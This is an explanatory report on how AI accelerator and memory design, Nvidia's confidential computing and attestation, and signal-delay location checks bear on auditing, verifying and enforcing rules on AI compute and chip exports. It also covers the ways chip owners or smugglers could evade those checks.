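# How the design of AI chips and their memory affects auditing, verification and regulation

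## The parts of an AI chip and what an inspector would need to know

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the matrix arithmetic that neural networks consist of. The model behind a chatbot is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights over weeks of computation, and running the finished model, called inference, means multiplying new inputs by them. Both use the same kind of chip, often thousands of them in one building, and this has drawn the attention of governments. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

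Developers currently count those operations themselves. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European law, a since-revoked 2023 US order and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found no independent technical means of checking a developer's figures in any of them. Whether an outsider could count the operations depends on the design of the chip, its memory and the links around it.

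### Why regulators look at chips

A chip is a physical object that sits in one place and draws power, while anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm to another country in minutes, possibly unnoticed. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that this difference makes it easier for states to put checkable controls on computing hardware than on data or algorithms. Ansari adds that sellers and licensing offices can keep a buyer from getting advanced chips, and that lawmakers can write a number of computing operations into a rule.

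*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule for them could exempt the chips in phones and cars. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, names three critical inputs in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*: logic wafers and advanced packaging, both from TSMC of Taiwan, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. It estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together consumed over 90% of the world's supply of that packaging and memory, by value, in 2025. A government that wanted AI chips to work differently would therefore need the cooperation of perhaps ten companies. China's Huawei, which sells its own Ascend chips at home, would probably not be among them.

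Outsiders can count these chips only roughly, though. One Epoch AI analysis estimates that by the end of 2025 customers had bought computing power equal to roughly 20 million of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Such figures come from company accounts, analysts and press reports, and in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* the top of a typical uncertainty range is about twice the bottom. A very large number of smuggled chips could go undetected within that range. The makers could count far more accurately than any outsider because they have serial numbers and invoices.

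The case for hardware may also weaken with time. Better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, developers can spread a training run over several sites, and Ansari thinks the period in which so few firms control manufacturing is already ending. New hardware is slow by comparison. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop a meter on the chip, then another 4 years before enough such chips are in use. Harack and colleagues assume the worst about algorithms and scattered training and still judge that states could verify rules for data centres after a few years of serious effort. But on their assumptions inspectors would have the much bigger job of covering small data centres as well as large ones.

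### Inside one accelerator

Nvidia's 2026 Rubin GPU is a good example because the company has described it at length in two technical posts, *Inside NVIDIA Rubin GPU Architecture* and *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform*. The speeds in these posts are peaks, and real workloads run slower.

Two pieces of silicon, or dies, sit at the centre of the chip, and a fast link joins them into one processor. They hold 224 streaming multiprocessors, the units that execute programs, and 896 tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices. With 4-bit numbers, the processor does up to 35 quadrillion operations a second in training and 50 quadrillion in inference. Inputs, weights and results are all unencrypted here, but they pass through far too fast for any outside instrument to record.

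The surviving record of a chip's work is a set of totals. Ansari, drawing on work at the think tank RAND, notes that the older H100 already has performance counters, which are registers that add up operations, memory accesses, traffic on the links and power draw. Engineers included them for debugging. Software can reach them through the firmware, so an inspector can trust a reading supplied by an operator only as far as they trust the operator.

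The compute dies have little room for storage, so the weights are kept beside them in HBM. Each HBM stack in Rubin has twelve memory dies, and the GPU carries up to 288 GB. That would take eight stacks at 36 GB each, the most that Samsung (2026) offers in a twelve-layer stack. The stacks hold the weights, the activations (intermediate results) and the KV cache, the model's working record of the text so far. An inspector who could read this memory at a chosen moment could tell which model the chip was running. But the inspector would also have access to the weights, which may be the developer's most valuable secret, and this causes much of the difficulty of the subject.

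Every stack sits on a base die, which carries signals between the memory layers and the processor. The base die used to be a simple part, but the newest generation, HBM4, doubled the data connections to 2,048 per stack. Tom's Hardware's *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup as TSMC and GUC detail HBM4* explains that a memory factory's process could hardly route so many wires. Makers therefore switched to the processes used for ordinary processors. SK hynix, which built its own base dies up to the previous generation, now buys them from TSMC, while Samsung makes them in-house, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026). TrendForce also reports that in the custom version of the next generation, the base die will include the memory controller, which normally sits in the processor.

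HBM makers want base dies built on a logic process for speed and efficiency. Such a process also lets designers add circuits to the base die. Because every weight that the processor fetches from HBM crosses this die, one of those circuits could in principle meter traffic. Inspection would then involve the memory company as well as the GPU designer.

The processor and memory stacks share one package, connected by very short wires. For an inspector, the package is a physical boundary because anyone who wants to probe those wires has to open it, which is hard to do without leaving traces or breaking the chip.

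Firmware is the low-level software that starts the chip and manages its power, memory and counters. Whoever controls the firmware controls the counter readings, so an inspector first has to establish which firmware is running. The chip's root of trust is a small block of circuitry built for this purpose. It holds a secret key and checks the firmware's digital signature before the chip starts. It can also use the key to sign statements about the chip's identity and software, a procedure called attestation. These statements are the only output of the chip that an outsider can check without trusting the operator. They are reliable only as long as nobody extracts the key, because anyone who has it can sign false statements.

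Large models need many chips at once. Nvidia's interconnect, NVLink, connects 72 Rubin GPUs in one rack that software can treat as a single accelerator. These links carry partial results between chips and, during training, the shared corrections to the model's weights. The rack's switches already stream detailed data on link traffic to the operator for maintenance, and this data could help show how many chips are working together.

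Every two GPUs also share a host processor, which runs the operator's ordinary software, loads programs and feeds in data. Its logs list the names of jobs, files and users, so they are the easiest evidence to read, but they are also the easiest to alter. Network cards connect the host and the GPUs to the rest of the data centre.

| Path | Peak rate per GPU | Time to move 288 GB | What travels on it |
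|---|---|---|---|
| Processor to HBM | 22 TB/s | 13 milliseconds | Weights, activations, KV cache |
| GPU to GPU in the rack (NVLink) | 3.6 TB/s, both directions together | 0.16 seconds | Partial results, corrections to the weights |
| GPU to host processor (NVLink-C2C) | 1.8 TB/s, both directions together | 0.32 seconds | Programs, input data, overflow from HBM |
| GPU to host and devices (PCIe) | 256 GB/s, both directions together | 2.3 seconds | Commands, data for attached devices |
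| Network beyond the rack | 200 GB/s each way | 1.4 seconds | Training data, prompts and answers, traffic between racks |

The rates are Nvidia's, and the times are calculated from them using half of each two-way figure. The network is an attractive place to record because it carries about a hundredth of the traffic that passes between processor and memory, but much of the work never crosses it. A model that fits inside one rack can answer questions all day with little more than text entering or leaving the rack. Rubin can also encrypt its links to other GPUs, the host and devices, in which case a recorder on those links would capture the volume and timing of the traffic but not its content.

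### Auditing, verification and enforcement

An auditor tries to find out what a developer's chips did from logs, counters and electricity bills, whether or not the developer has made a claim about them. A verifier starts with a claim, such as that training a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations, and looks for evidence that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. Enforcement restricts what the chips can do. For example, a chip that halted at a licensed number of operations would keep the developer under the limit regardless of what the developer claimed.

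Ansari sorts 20 hardware mechanisms into similar categories (with "monitoring" in place of auditing) and finds that the ones a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training, are the least mature.

Harack and colleagues use "prover" for the party that tries to show it is keeping a rule and "verifier" for the party that weighs the evidence. Under a treaty, a state may be both at once. Some methods work without the prover's help. Satellite pictures can reveal a new data centre, but they show almost nothing about the computations inside, so a verifier checking compliance with computing rules depends on the prover's cooperation. The prover has a reason to hold back, because the records that would convince a rival may contain military or commercial secrets.

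Auditing, verification and enforcement place different demands on a chip. Ordinary logs are enough to audit a willing company. Verification has to withstand an owner who may want to cheat and who has the chip in their own building, with the tools and time to tamper with it. Enforcement needs the same resistance to tampering and very few false alarms, since an error would stop somebody's lawful work. O'Gara and colleagues therefore treat limits on cluster size, and chips that run only under a licence, as options for cases where the risk warrants them.

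### What an inspector may ask

An inspector's possible questions range from harmless to intrusive. One is which chip is being inspected. A serial number on a label is weak evidence, because someone can move the label to another chip. If the chip has a root of trust, the inspector can send it a random number to sign and check the signature against the maker's record of that unit.

It is harder to verify where a chip is. An accelerator works the same way wherever it is, and an inspector can't tell from its signature which city it is in. O'Gara and colleagues study this problem because they see evidence of large-scale diversion of chips to countries under US export controls. A cheap location check would let an owner show that the chips are still where they should be.

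A counter measures the amount of computing done by one chip, but the rules apply to training runs. At its peak training rate, a single Rubin GPU would need about nine years to do 10²⁵ operations, and a full rack of 72 would need about 46 days. An inspector therefore has to add up many counters and know which chips took part, which is why O'Gara and colleagues give so much attention to verifying how a cluster is wired together. An upper limit is especially hard to check, because the total leaves out any chips the inspector doesn't know about.

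An inspector would need to know whether a chip was training a model or running one. In large training runs the GPUs compute and communicate in step, and their power draw rises and falls together. Ansari reports that in cooperative settings, classifiers using signals such as power, network traffic and memory use have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against an operator who disguises the job. Training and running a model can also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs the model to produce answers and then adjusts its weights according to how good the answers were, all within one job.

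To identify a model, an inspector needs its weights or a fingerprint of them, which is a short number that software computes from the weight file and that changes if any weight changes. Harack and colleagues include fingerprint attestation among their possible mechanisms. It would let an inspector match a running model to a registered one without reading the weights. The fingerprint would not reveal what the model can do, and even slight further training would change it.

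### Chips for sale and chips for in-house use

Nvidia and AMD make merchant chips, which they sell to outside customers. After the sale, the maker still writes the firmware and keeps the records of the keys, but the buyer has the hardware. Makers can have commercial reasons to want to know how buyers use the chips. For example, O'Gara and colleagues point out that customers have bought Nvidia's gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them for AI training, against the company's terms of service.

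Google and Amazon also design chips, the TPU and the Trainium, chiefly for their own data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, because of its TPUs. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

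Diversion is mainly a problem with merchant chips, since a TPU that never leaves Google's buildings is unlikely to reach a smuggler. But merchant chips have an advantage in verification, because when a cloud company runs Nvidia GPUs, the keys behind an attestation come from a firm other than the prover. When Google runs its own TPUs, the prover also designed the chip, so the chip's signature adds little evidence beyond Google's own statement unless someone outside Google has examined the design or has evidence from another source.

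The division is becoming less strict. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Broadcom, Google's partner in producing the TPU, plans to sell the chips to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. A TPU sold to Anthropic would be made and operated by different companies, so its attestations would be more useful to a verifier. Someone may also want to check its location.

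## Nvidia's confidential computing mode: what a chip can prove about itself

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs can already sign statements about their identity and firmware. This is part of confidential computing, a mode that hides a customer's data and code from whoever operates the machine. Nvidia introduced the mode with the H100, from its Hopper generation, and extended it in the next two, Blackwell and Rubin. It built the mode for companies that run their models on other people's machines, and several design choices that suit those companies make an inspector's job harder.

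### Why customers wanted it

A company that runs its model on rented GPUs puts the weights and its users' questions on someone else's machines. Encryption can protect this data on a disk or a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before computing with it, and a server's administrators can normally read the server's memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, an Nvidia white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), gives privacy laws and the value of the models as reasons to protect data while it is being processed. Nvidia lists Apple as an adopter of its confidential computing mode, for the part of Apple Intelligence that runs on servers. It also lists Dell and SpaceXAI, which use the mode to protect model weights on machines in customers' own buildings.

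Intel's and AMD's main processors could already run a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the operator's software never holds. This protection did not cover GPUs. Nvidia's engineers got the idea of extending it to GPUs from an existing feature of their graphics chips, which stops people from copying decoded films out of memory. Customers got early access to the H100's version in July 2023 and general access in February 2024.

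### An attestation, step by step

Before sending any secrets to a rented machine, a customer wants evidence that it contains a genuine Nvidia GPU, with the right firmware and with confidential mode switched on. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), first circulated as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructs how an H100 supplies this evidence. Nvidia publishes only overviews and keeps most of the firmware closed, so the researchers intercepted messages between Nvidia's software and the chip and compared them with the company's patents.

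The procedure begins in the factory:

1. Nvidia burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each GPU has a different key, nobody can change it later, and only a small security processor on the chip can read it. Nvidia also issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU.
2. Each time the GPU starts, it checks the signature on its firmware and also measures the firmware, meaning that it computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the code. It then mixes its fused secret with some of these measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, so a change to that firmware would change the key.
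3. The verifier, which can be a program in the customer's virtual machine or a service run by Nvidia, collects a chain of five certificates. The lowest belongs to the attestation key and the highest to Nvidia itself. The verifier uses its own copy of the top certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplied the others, and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them.
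4. The verifier sends the GPU a fresh random number, which the GPU has to include in its answer. Otherwise an operator could record a good answer once and replay it for years.
5. The GPU returns a report signed with the attestation key. It has 64 records, each with a hash of some piece of firmware or some setting, along with the versions of the driver and firmware.
6. The verifier checks the signature, downloads Nvidia's list of correct hashes for those versions, and compares the two. One mismatch is enough to fail the GPU. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state, and only then will it run programs.

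The GPU's signed report covers its firmware and settings but doesn't identify the customer's AI software, which starts out in the confidential virtual machine. To check that software, the verifier needs a second signed report from the host processor, with a hash of what the virtual machine loaded at launch. On Hopper and most Blackwell servers, Intel or AMD makes the host processor, so the verifier has to trust that company as well as Nvidia. In a Rubin rack, the host processor is Nvidia's own Vera, so both reports depend on Nvidia.

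After a successful check, the customer can send the virtual machine the key that decrypts the model. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes the check as typically a one-time event at startup, so it does not slow later requests. An inspector who wanted evidence from the middle of a three-month training run would therefore have to arrange further checks.

Nvidia also supplies the hashes that count as correct. Nvidia says the Rubin version also works with stored results or with no outside connection, for customers who can't depend on its servers. This could matter under a treaty, since a government might not want a foreign company to learn through its servers when and where inspections take place.

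### How data travels between host and GPU

The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU first agree on a shared secret, using a standard exchange that prevents an eavesdropper from working out the secret. They then derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's protected memory directly, so the two sides pass data through a bounce buffer, which is ordinary memory that anyone on the machine can read. The virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in the buffer. The GPU fetches it, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. Each message has a tag that shows whether it was altered, and both ends count the messages, so an old message sent again will fail. Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt data on the link itself and skip the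 buffer if the host processor and software support it. Rubin racks use this method.

A firewall on the chip stops the host from reading the protected region or most of the GPU's control registers. To see how much was still visible, Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million register positions that a host can address on an H100. About 8% returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 positions did in confidential mode. They couldn't tell what some of them were for and asked Nvidia to explain.

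The researchers also found some leaks. The GPU and its driver encrypted the contents of commands but left some of the surrounding bookkeeping readable, and how long certain transfers took gave some indication of their size. An inspector could perhaps learn from this that a GPU was busy, but not what it was working on. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia, so an inspection method that relied on the leaks might stop working after an update.

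Confidential computing mode slows the GPUs somewhat. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same jobs with the mode on and off on a server with eight B200s. With it on, a well-configured server answered about 1 to 3% fewer requests, and a badly configured one answered 30 to 40% fewer. Training on all eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower, because training involves so much encrypted traffic between the GPUs. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across several servers. In Nvidia's own tests on the newer B300, inference slowed by between 1% and 7.5%.

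The slowdown in training matters more for regulation, because rules like the EU's count training operations. A developer that trains its own model in its own building has no outside operator to hide from, so it has little reason to give up a tenth of its speed. A regulator that wants attested training runs would probably have to require or subsidize them.

### Memory, counters and the size of a session

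Nvidia leaves HBM unencrypted on the H100. The compute units need readable code and data at terabytes per second. Nvidia treats the memory as safe because it sits inside the package, where it is hard to insert an interposer, a device that records what passes through a connection. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential AI services, also reports that Nvidia GPUs up to Blackwell encrypt the links but not the cores or HBM. Asad and Grunseid write that data remain encrypted in GPU memory as well, but they assumed this protection and tested only its speed. Nvidia says that the mode protects memory on Rubin, but the encrypted paths it lists all run between chips or to attached devices, so HBM is probably unencrypted there too.

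Because this choice leaves the traffic between the GPU and its memory readable, a meter on the HBM base die could in principle compute a fingerprint of a model's weights as they passed. If the GPU encrypted everything it sent to memory, the meter could count bytes but could not identify the model. A circuit that can read the weights could also copy them, so a developer might reasonably refuse to have one in its chips.

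The loss of performance counters is a more immediate problem for an inspector. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that the full confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell disables them, because someone who could watch them might infer what a customer's program was doing. Asad and Grunseid found that in this mode Nvidia's profiling tool stopped tracing the GPU's work on their B200s and the usual timers became unreliable. A developer mode keeps the encryption and unblocks the counters, and the attestation report shows whether that mode is on.

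Ansari discusses adapting the H100's existing counters to measure computation for regulators, and rates this the cheapest of the metering designs and the weakest against cheating. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a privileged administrator can reset or forge the counters when confidential mode is off. Turning the mode fully on prevents this interference, but the counters then don't run. An inspector would want the signed report to include a total count of operations, which current Nvidia GPUs don't supply.

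The number of GPUs that one protected session can cover has grown quickly, so older descriptions are out of date. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s in their server but could use the mode on only one at a time. As late as August 2025, Nvidia's release notes (2025) listed only single-GPU sessions for Blackwell, although the white paper updated that month described sessions of up to eight. Asad and Grunseid ran their tests on all eight GPUs.

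| Product | GPUs in one session | Host processor | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200, standard mode | 1 | Intel or AMD | None within the session |
| H100 and H200, Protected PCIe mode | 8 | Intel or AMD | Unencrypted |
| B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Intel or AMD | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Nvidia Vera | Encrypted |

In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, Nvidia dropped encryption between the GPUs for speed and extended attestation to the four switches that connect them. Nvidia restored the encryption in Blackwell. A recorder on the links inside a server could therefore read the traffic in that Hopper mode, but not on a Blackwell server.

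An attested session that spans 72 GPUs instead of eight could cover a whole training run large enough to reach the EU's threshold. At the peak rates that Nvidia gives for 4-bit training, a Rubin rack would reach it in 46 days, while eight Blackwell GPUs would need about four years. The largest developers, however, use many racks at once. The programme of CC Summit (2026), an industry conference, includes a talk on Nvidia's work to extend the mode across several machines and on the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one system.

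Blackwell racks that combine 72 GPUs with Nvidia's older Grace processor initially lacked confidential computing. This was a large gap, because Nvidia says racks of this kind are used for many of today's largest AI deployments. Its own comparison table shows no confidential computing for Grace. According to Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential computing services, Nvidia announced a form of the mode for these existing systems on 21 October 2026. This form, called Confidential Bare Metal, differs from the ordinary version in a way that matters to inspectors.

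### Hiding work from the operator and the inspector

In this mode a cloud company can't read its customer's work, and neither can an inspector who relies on the company for information. The company still knows how many GPUs the customer rented and for how long. It can also measure electricity use, and Asad and Grunseid found that the mode left power use unchanged or slightly lower. But the classifiers that Ansari describes for telling AI training from other jobs also used readings of how busy the accelerator cores and memory were. The company would probably lose those readings, because Nvidia shuts off the counters and lets the server's management controller see only the card's general health.

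Regulators' goals of protecting privacy and monitoring AI development can therefore conflict. Privacy laws encourage companies to use confidential computing, which makes each customer that uses it harder to monitor through the cloud company. An inspector could ask for the mode to stay off, but that would expose the developer's weights and its users' data to the cloud company, and the signed reports would no longer show a protected session.

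One way around the conflict is to attest software that the inspector has supplied or approved. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the model in a data centre is the one that the developer registered. The regulator and developer agree on a short program that outputs only a fingerprint of a model's weights. Both read its source code and work out its hash. The operator then starts a confidential virtual machine containing the program, and both parties check the signed reports and the hash. Once the developer is satisfied that the program is the agreed one, it sends the program the key to the weights. The regulator receives only the fingerprint and compares it with the registered one.

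This would work only for the weights loaded into that one virtual machine, and the developer could serve its customers a different model from another one. To rule that out, the agreed program would have to be part of the software that handles customers' requests, and the regulator would need to approve every version of that software, which is much larger than a fingerprinting program and changes often. The hash of a general AI framework would also be weak evidence by itself, because the same framework can train or run almost any model, depending on the data and instructions it receives after launch.

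Confidential Bare Metal gives the developer more control. In the ordinary version, the cloud company runs the server and the customer has a protected virtual machine inside it. In the bare-metal version, the customer controls the whole machine and, Super Protocol notes, must build and secure the operating system and all the other software. Nvidia presents this as a benefit for AI labs, which "operate and verify the environment themselves" and keep the infrastructure provider out. If the lab is also the party under inspection, an outside inspector would have to review the entire system the lab had put together, of which the regulator's short program would be only a small part.

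Attestation may become available without the privacy mode. The CC Summit talk also covered Nvidia's plans to use attestation for monitoring fleets of GPUs and for out-of-band checks, which go through a server's management channel instead of the customer's software. An inspector could then find out which chips were present, and what firmware they had, without asking the customer to change its software.

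### What a successful attestation leaves open

Passing every check shows that a GPU is genuine and that it started with approved firmware and settings. The report does not include a count of the operations the GPU has performed. A GPU that passed on Monday could sit idle or run at full speed all week, and its report on Friday might contain the same measurements.

The attestation report doesn't show what the chip is used for either. Monfared and colleagues write that attestation in general can confirm where a workload came from and that it is isolated from others, but not how anyone uses the hardware. They add that the H100 has no sealed log that someone could check afterwards to find out.

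The GPU's measurements are also only as informative as the Nvidia reference values they are compared with. A match shows that the firmware is the version Nvidia released, but it doesn't show whether that version has a flaw or a hidden function. Outsiders can't easily look for either while the code is closed.

Every certificate leads back to Nvidia's root key, so anyone who controlled that key could make a fake GPU pass as genuine. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also broken protections of this kind at low cost, and Nvidia says the mode is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Even more simply, an operator can disconnect the machine. Nvidia doesn't claim to prevent this, so an inspector can't get a response from a GPU if the operator doesn't allow it.

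Finally, a set of valid reports can't show that no other chips are in use, such as another thousand GPUs training a model in a different building. Nvidia issues an identity for each GPU it makes, and could in principle give an inspector the full list. The inspector would then know which GPUs had never produced a report, but not why. Some would be broken or still in a warehouse, and others might have been smuggled abroad. A GPU's signature can at least help an inspector who checks its location by timing its replies, because it confirms that the replies come from the right chip.

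## Checking a chip's location by signal delay

An inspector can put an upper limit on a chip's distance by sending it a message and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby, and the chip's signature shows that the right chip sent it. This method is called delay-based location verification. It is also called ping-based verification, after the short test messages, or pings, that engineers use to time a network connection. Its main use would be enforcing export controls.

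El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), drawing on an account in IEEE Spectrum, compares the idea to Apple's Find My, which shows people their lost phones on a map. Signal delay is much less precise, and only shows the verifier that the chip is somewhere within a circle, often hundreds of kilometres across.

### From a time to a distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out the scheme in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). The scheme relies on landmarks, which are ordinary servers whose locations the verifier knows.

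1. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key, such as the one behind its attestations, and returns it.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The landmark multiplies half the elapsed time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. If several landmarks do this, the chip has to be in the area where all their circles overlap.

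The chip doesn't need a reliable clock, because the landmark does the timing. Nvidia's and AMD's chips already have security modules, so IAPS thinks the companies could probably add the chip's part of the scheme through a firmware update.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Because the signal must travel to the chip and back, the chip can be at most 100 km from the landmark for each millisecond of round-trip time the landmark measures. The limit is *d* ≤ *vt*/2, where *d* is the distance to the chip, *v* is the signal's speed and *t* is the round-trip time.

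If a landmark in Singapore gets a signed answer from a chip after 3 ms, the chip is within about 300 km. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, because a signal would need at least 26 ms to get there and back. But it might be in Kuala Lumpur, which is roughly 300 km away. To tell Singapore from Malaysia, a verifier would need another landmark or a shorter delay.

IAPS worked through a similar case with real network measurements. A signal between Tokyo and Osaka took 4.665 ms one way, so a chip that responded that quickly would be within 933 km of Osaka and almost certainly not in China. A signal between Shanghai and Osaka took 24.24 ms, so a chip with that delay could be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka. Because that area also includes Japan, the verifier couldn't conclude that the second chip was in China, but its owner wouldn't have shown that it was outside China either.

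Short delays are much better evidence of a chip's location than long ones, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. The time a chip spends signing also counts as travel time, and every extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. A landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can slow replies but can't make them faster than the cable allows.

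### Why GPS is a poor substitute

GPS can give a position to within 3 to 100 metres, but it needs a clear signal from satellites. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* notes that this signal often can't get through the walls of a data centre. An AI chip would also need an antenna, and its designers have little room for one.

Security is the larger problem, because a GPS receiver calculates its position from signals that anyone can imitate. IAPS cites an attack that cost researchers about $200, and another in which a University of Texas team steered a yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. A smuggler could place a small transmitter next to the chip to make it appear to be in an approved building. Encrypted satellite signals would be harder to fake, but armed forces reserve them for their own use. Locating the chip by nearby mobile phone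 masts or Wi-Fi networks has the same weakness, and one researcher fooled such a system for less than $120.

A landmark measures the signal delay directly, so a chip's owner cannot fake the chip's location by reporting false coordinates. The owner would have to interfere with the signal's travel time or with the landmark.

### What an owner can do to the timing

The owner can easily slow a reply by holding it back for a few milliseconds or sending it by a roundabout route, but added delay can only make the circle bigger. If a chip in Singapore took 30 ms to answer, the radius would be 3,000 km and the verifier could no longer rule out Shenzhen. An honest owner gains nothing by adding delay, and a smuggler can't use it to make a chip in Shenzhen look closer to Singapore.

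The verifier therefore has to require the owner to prove where the chip is. IAPS recommends setting a fixed time limit for each landmark and treating any slower chip as unverified. The limit depends on the distance from the landmark to the nearest point of a restricted country, which may be much closer than that country's main technology hub. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that an unusually large circle of possible locations would itself be a reason for suspicion. That seems right for a chip that used to respond quickly, but a chip with a bad connection would also produce a large circle.

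Added delays are a bigger problem when a verifier tries to pinpoint a machine. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which a verifier estimated a machine's location. Added delays moved that estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. Export control officials can instead check whether a chip is outside China, which is easier and requires only an upper limit on distance.

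An owner might also try to speed up the signal by leasing dark fibre, which is spare cable that carries no public traffic and so has no congestion or detours. IAPS estimates that a line between Kaliningrad in Russia and Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km apart, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. IAPS treats this as a serious threat, but how serious it is depends on the maximum signal speed the verifier assumes. A leased line could exceed a maximum based on the observed speed of ordinary internet traffic, but not one of 200 km per millisecond, which is already the speed of light in a perfectly straight fibre.

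Radio links and satellite lasers could carry signals faster than fibre, because light travels faster through air and space than through glass. A cautious verifier could therefore calculate the distance limit from the speed of light in a vacuum. The 3 ms reply would then allow a radius of 450 km, still far short of Shenzhen. However, a larger number of honest owners would fail the check. IAPS tried this rule on real network times and thought it might leave more than half of the nearby machines unverified.

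Finally, an owner could attack the landmarks. IAPS reports that someone who controlled a third of them could shift a machine's estimated position by about 700 km. Putting landmarks in a country whose government wants to defeat the check would be risky, but the verifier still needs some close to the border. For example, a landmark in Gdansk would have to receive a chip's reply in less than a millisecond to distinguish a chip in Gdansk from one in Kaliningrad.

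### Cost, demonstrations and site visits

The landmarks would be cheap. IAPS thinks several dozen would cover the world, with a few for each distant continent and more around China and Russia. It estimates that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost less than $1 million in total. Each server would cost roughly $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to keep in a data centre, so forty landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years. Security for the landmarks, and staff to investigate chips that failed the check, could easily cost more than the servers.

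Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method has worked in demonstrations on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia has also developed optional location software that measures signal delays to its own servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. So the basic measurement works on chips that companies already own, but a successful demonstration is much weaker evidence that it would work against an owner who keeps the chip in a private building and wants the check to give the wrong answer.

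The usual alternative to delay checks is physical inspection. Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied the options for checking a chip's location. According to the summaries on CSET's *export controls* page, the two best methods were delay checks and physical inspections, and a cost-benefit analysis favoured delay checks. CSET recommends supplementing automatic delay checks with a small number of inspections.

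Combining landmark checks with inspections makes sense because the two methods fail in different ways. A landmark can test a chip every day at almost no cost, while an inspector can count chips that are switched off and notice an empty server rack. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also considers remote video and likewise suggests using several methods together. It describes site inspections as effective but labour-intensive, and the US export control agency has few staff for the number of chips it would have to track.

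### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Delay checks work only if the chip's signing key stays secret. Suppose an owner extracts the key from a chip in Singapore, copies it to a cheap computer in the same room, and ships the chip to Shenzhen. The computer can then answer the landmark in 3 ms with a valid signature. Without the key, it would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait at least 26 ms for the reply.

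In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) warn that an attacker with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope might be able to read a key out of the silicon. They propose identifying the chip by small physical differences instead, so that there would be no key to steal.

The differences come from the way a GPU is built. Its compute units, called streaming multiprocessors, are spread across the silicon, and a network of tiny wires connects them to the memory. A unit gets its data slightly sooner if it is closer to the part of memory it needs. Manufacturing also leaves some units a little faster than others, even in two chips of the same model. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), by Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, used these differences to track people on the web. A website's program had the GPU draw an image, gave a slow part of the work to one unit at a time, and measured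 how long the whole drawing took, which revealed that unit's speed.

In Tee and Happel's program, the units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The number each unit reads shows its place in the order. Over many rounds, the program builds a long list of the order in which the units reached the counter, and this list is the fingerprint.

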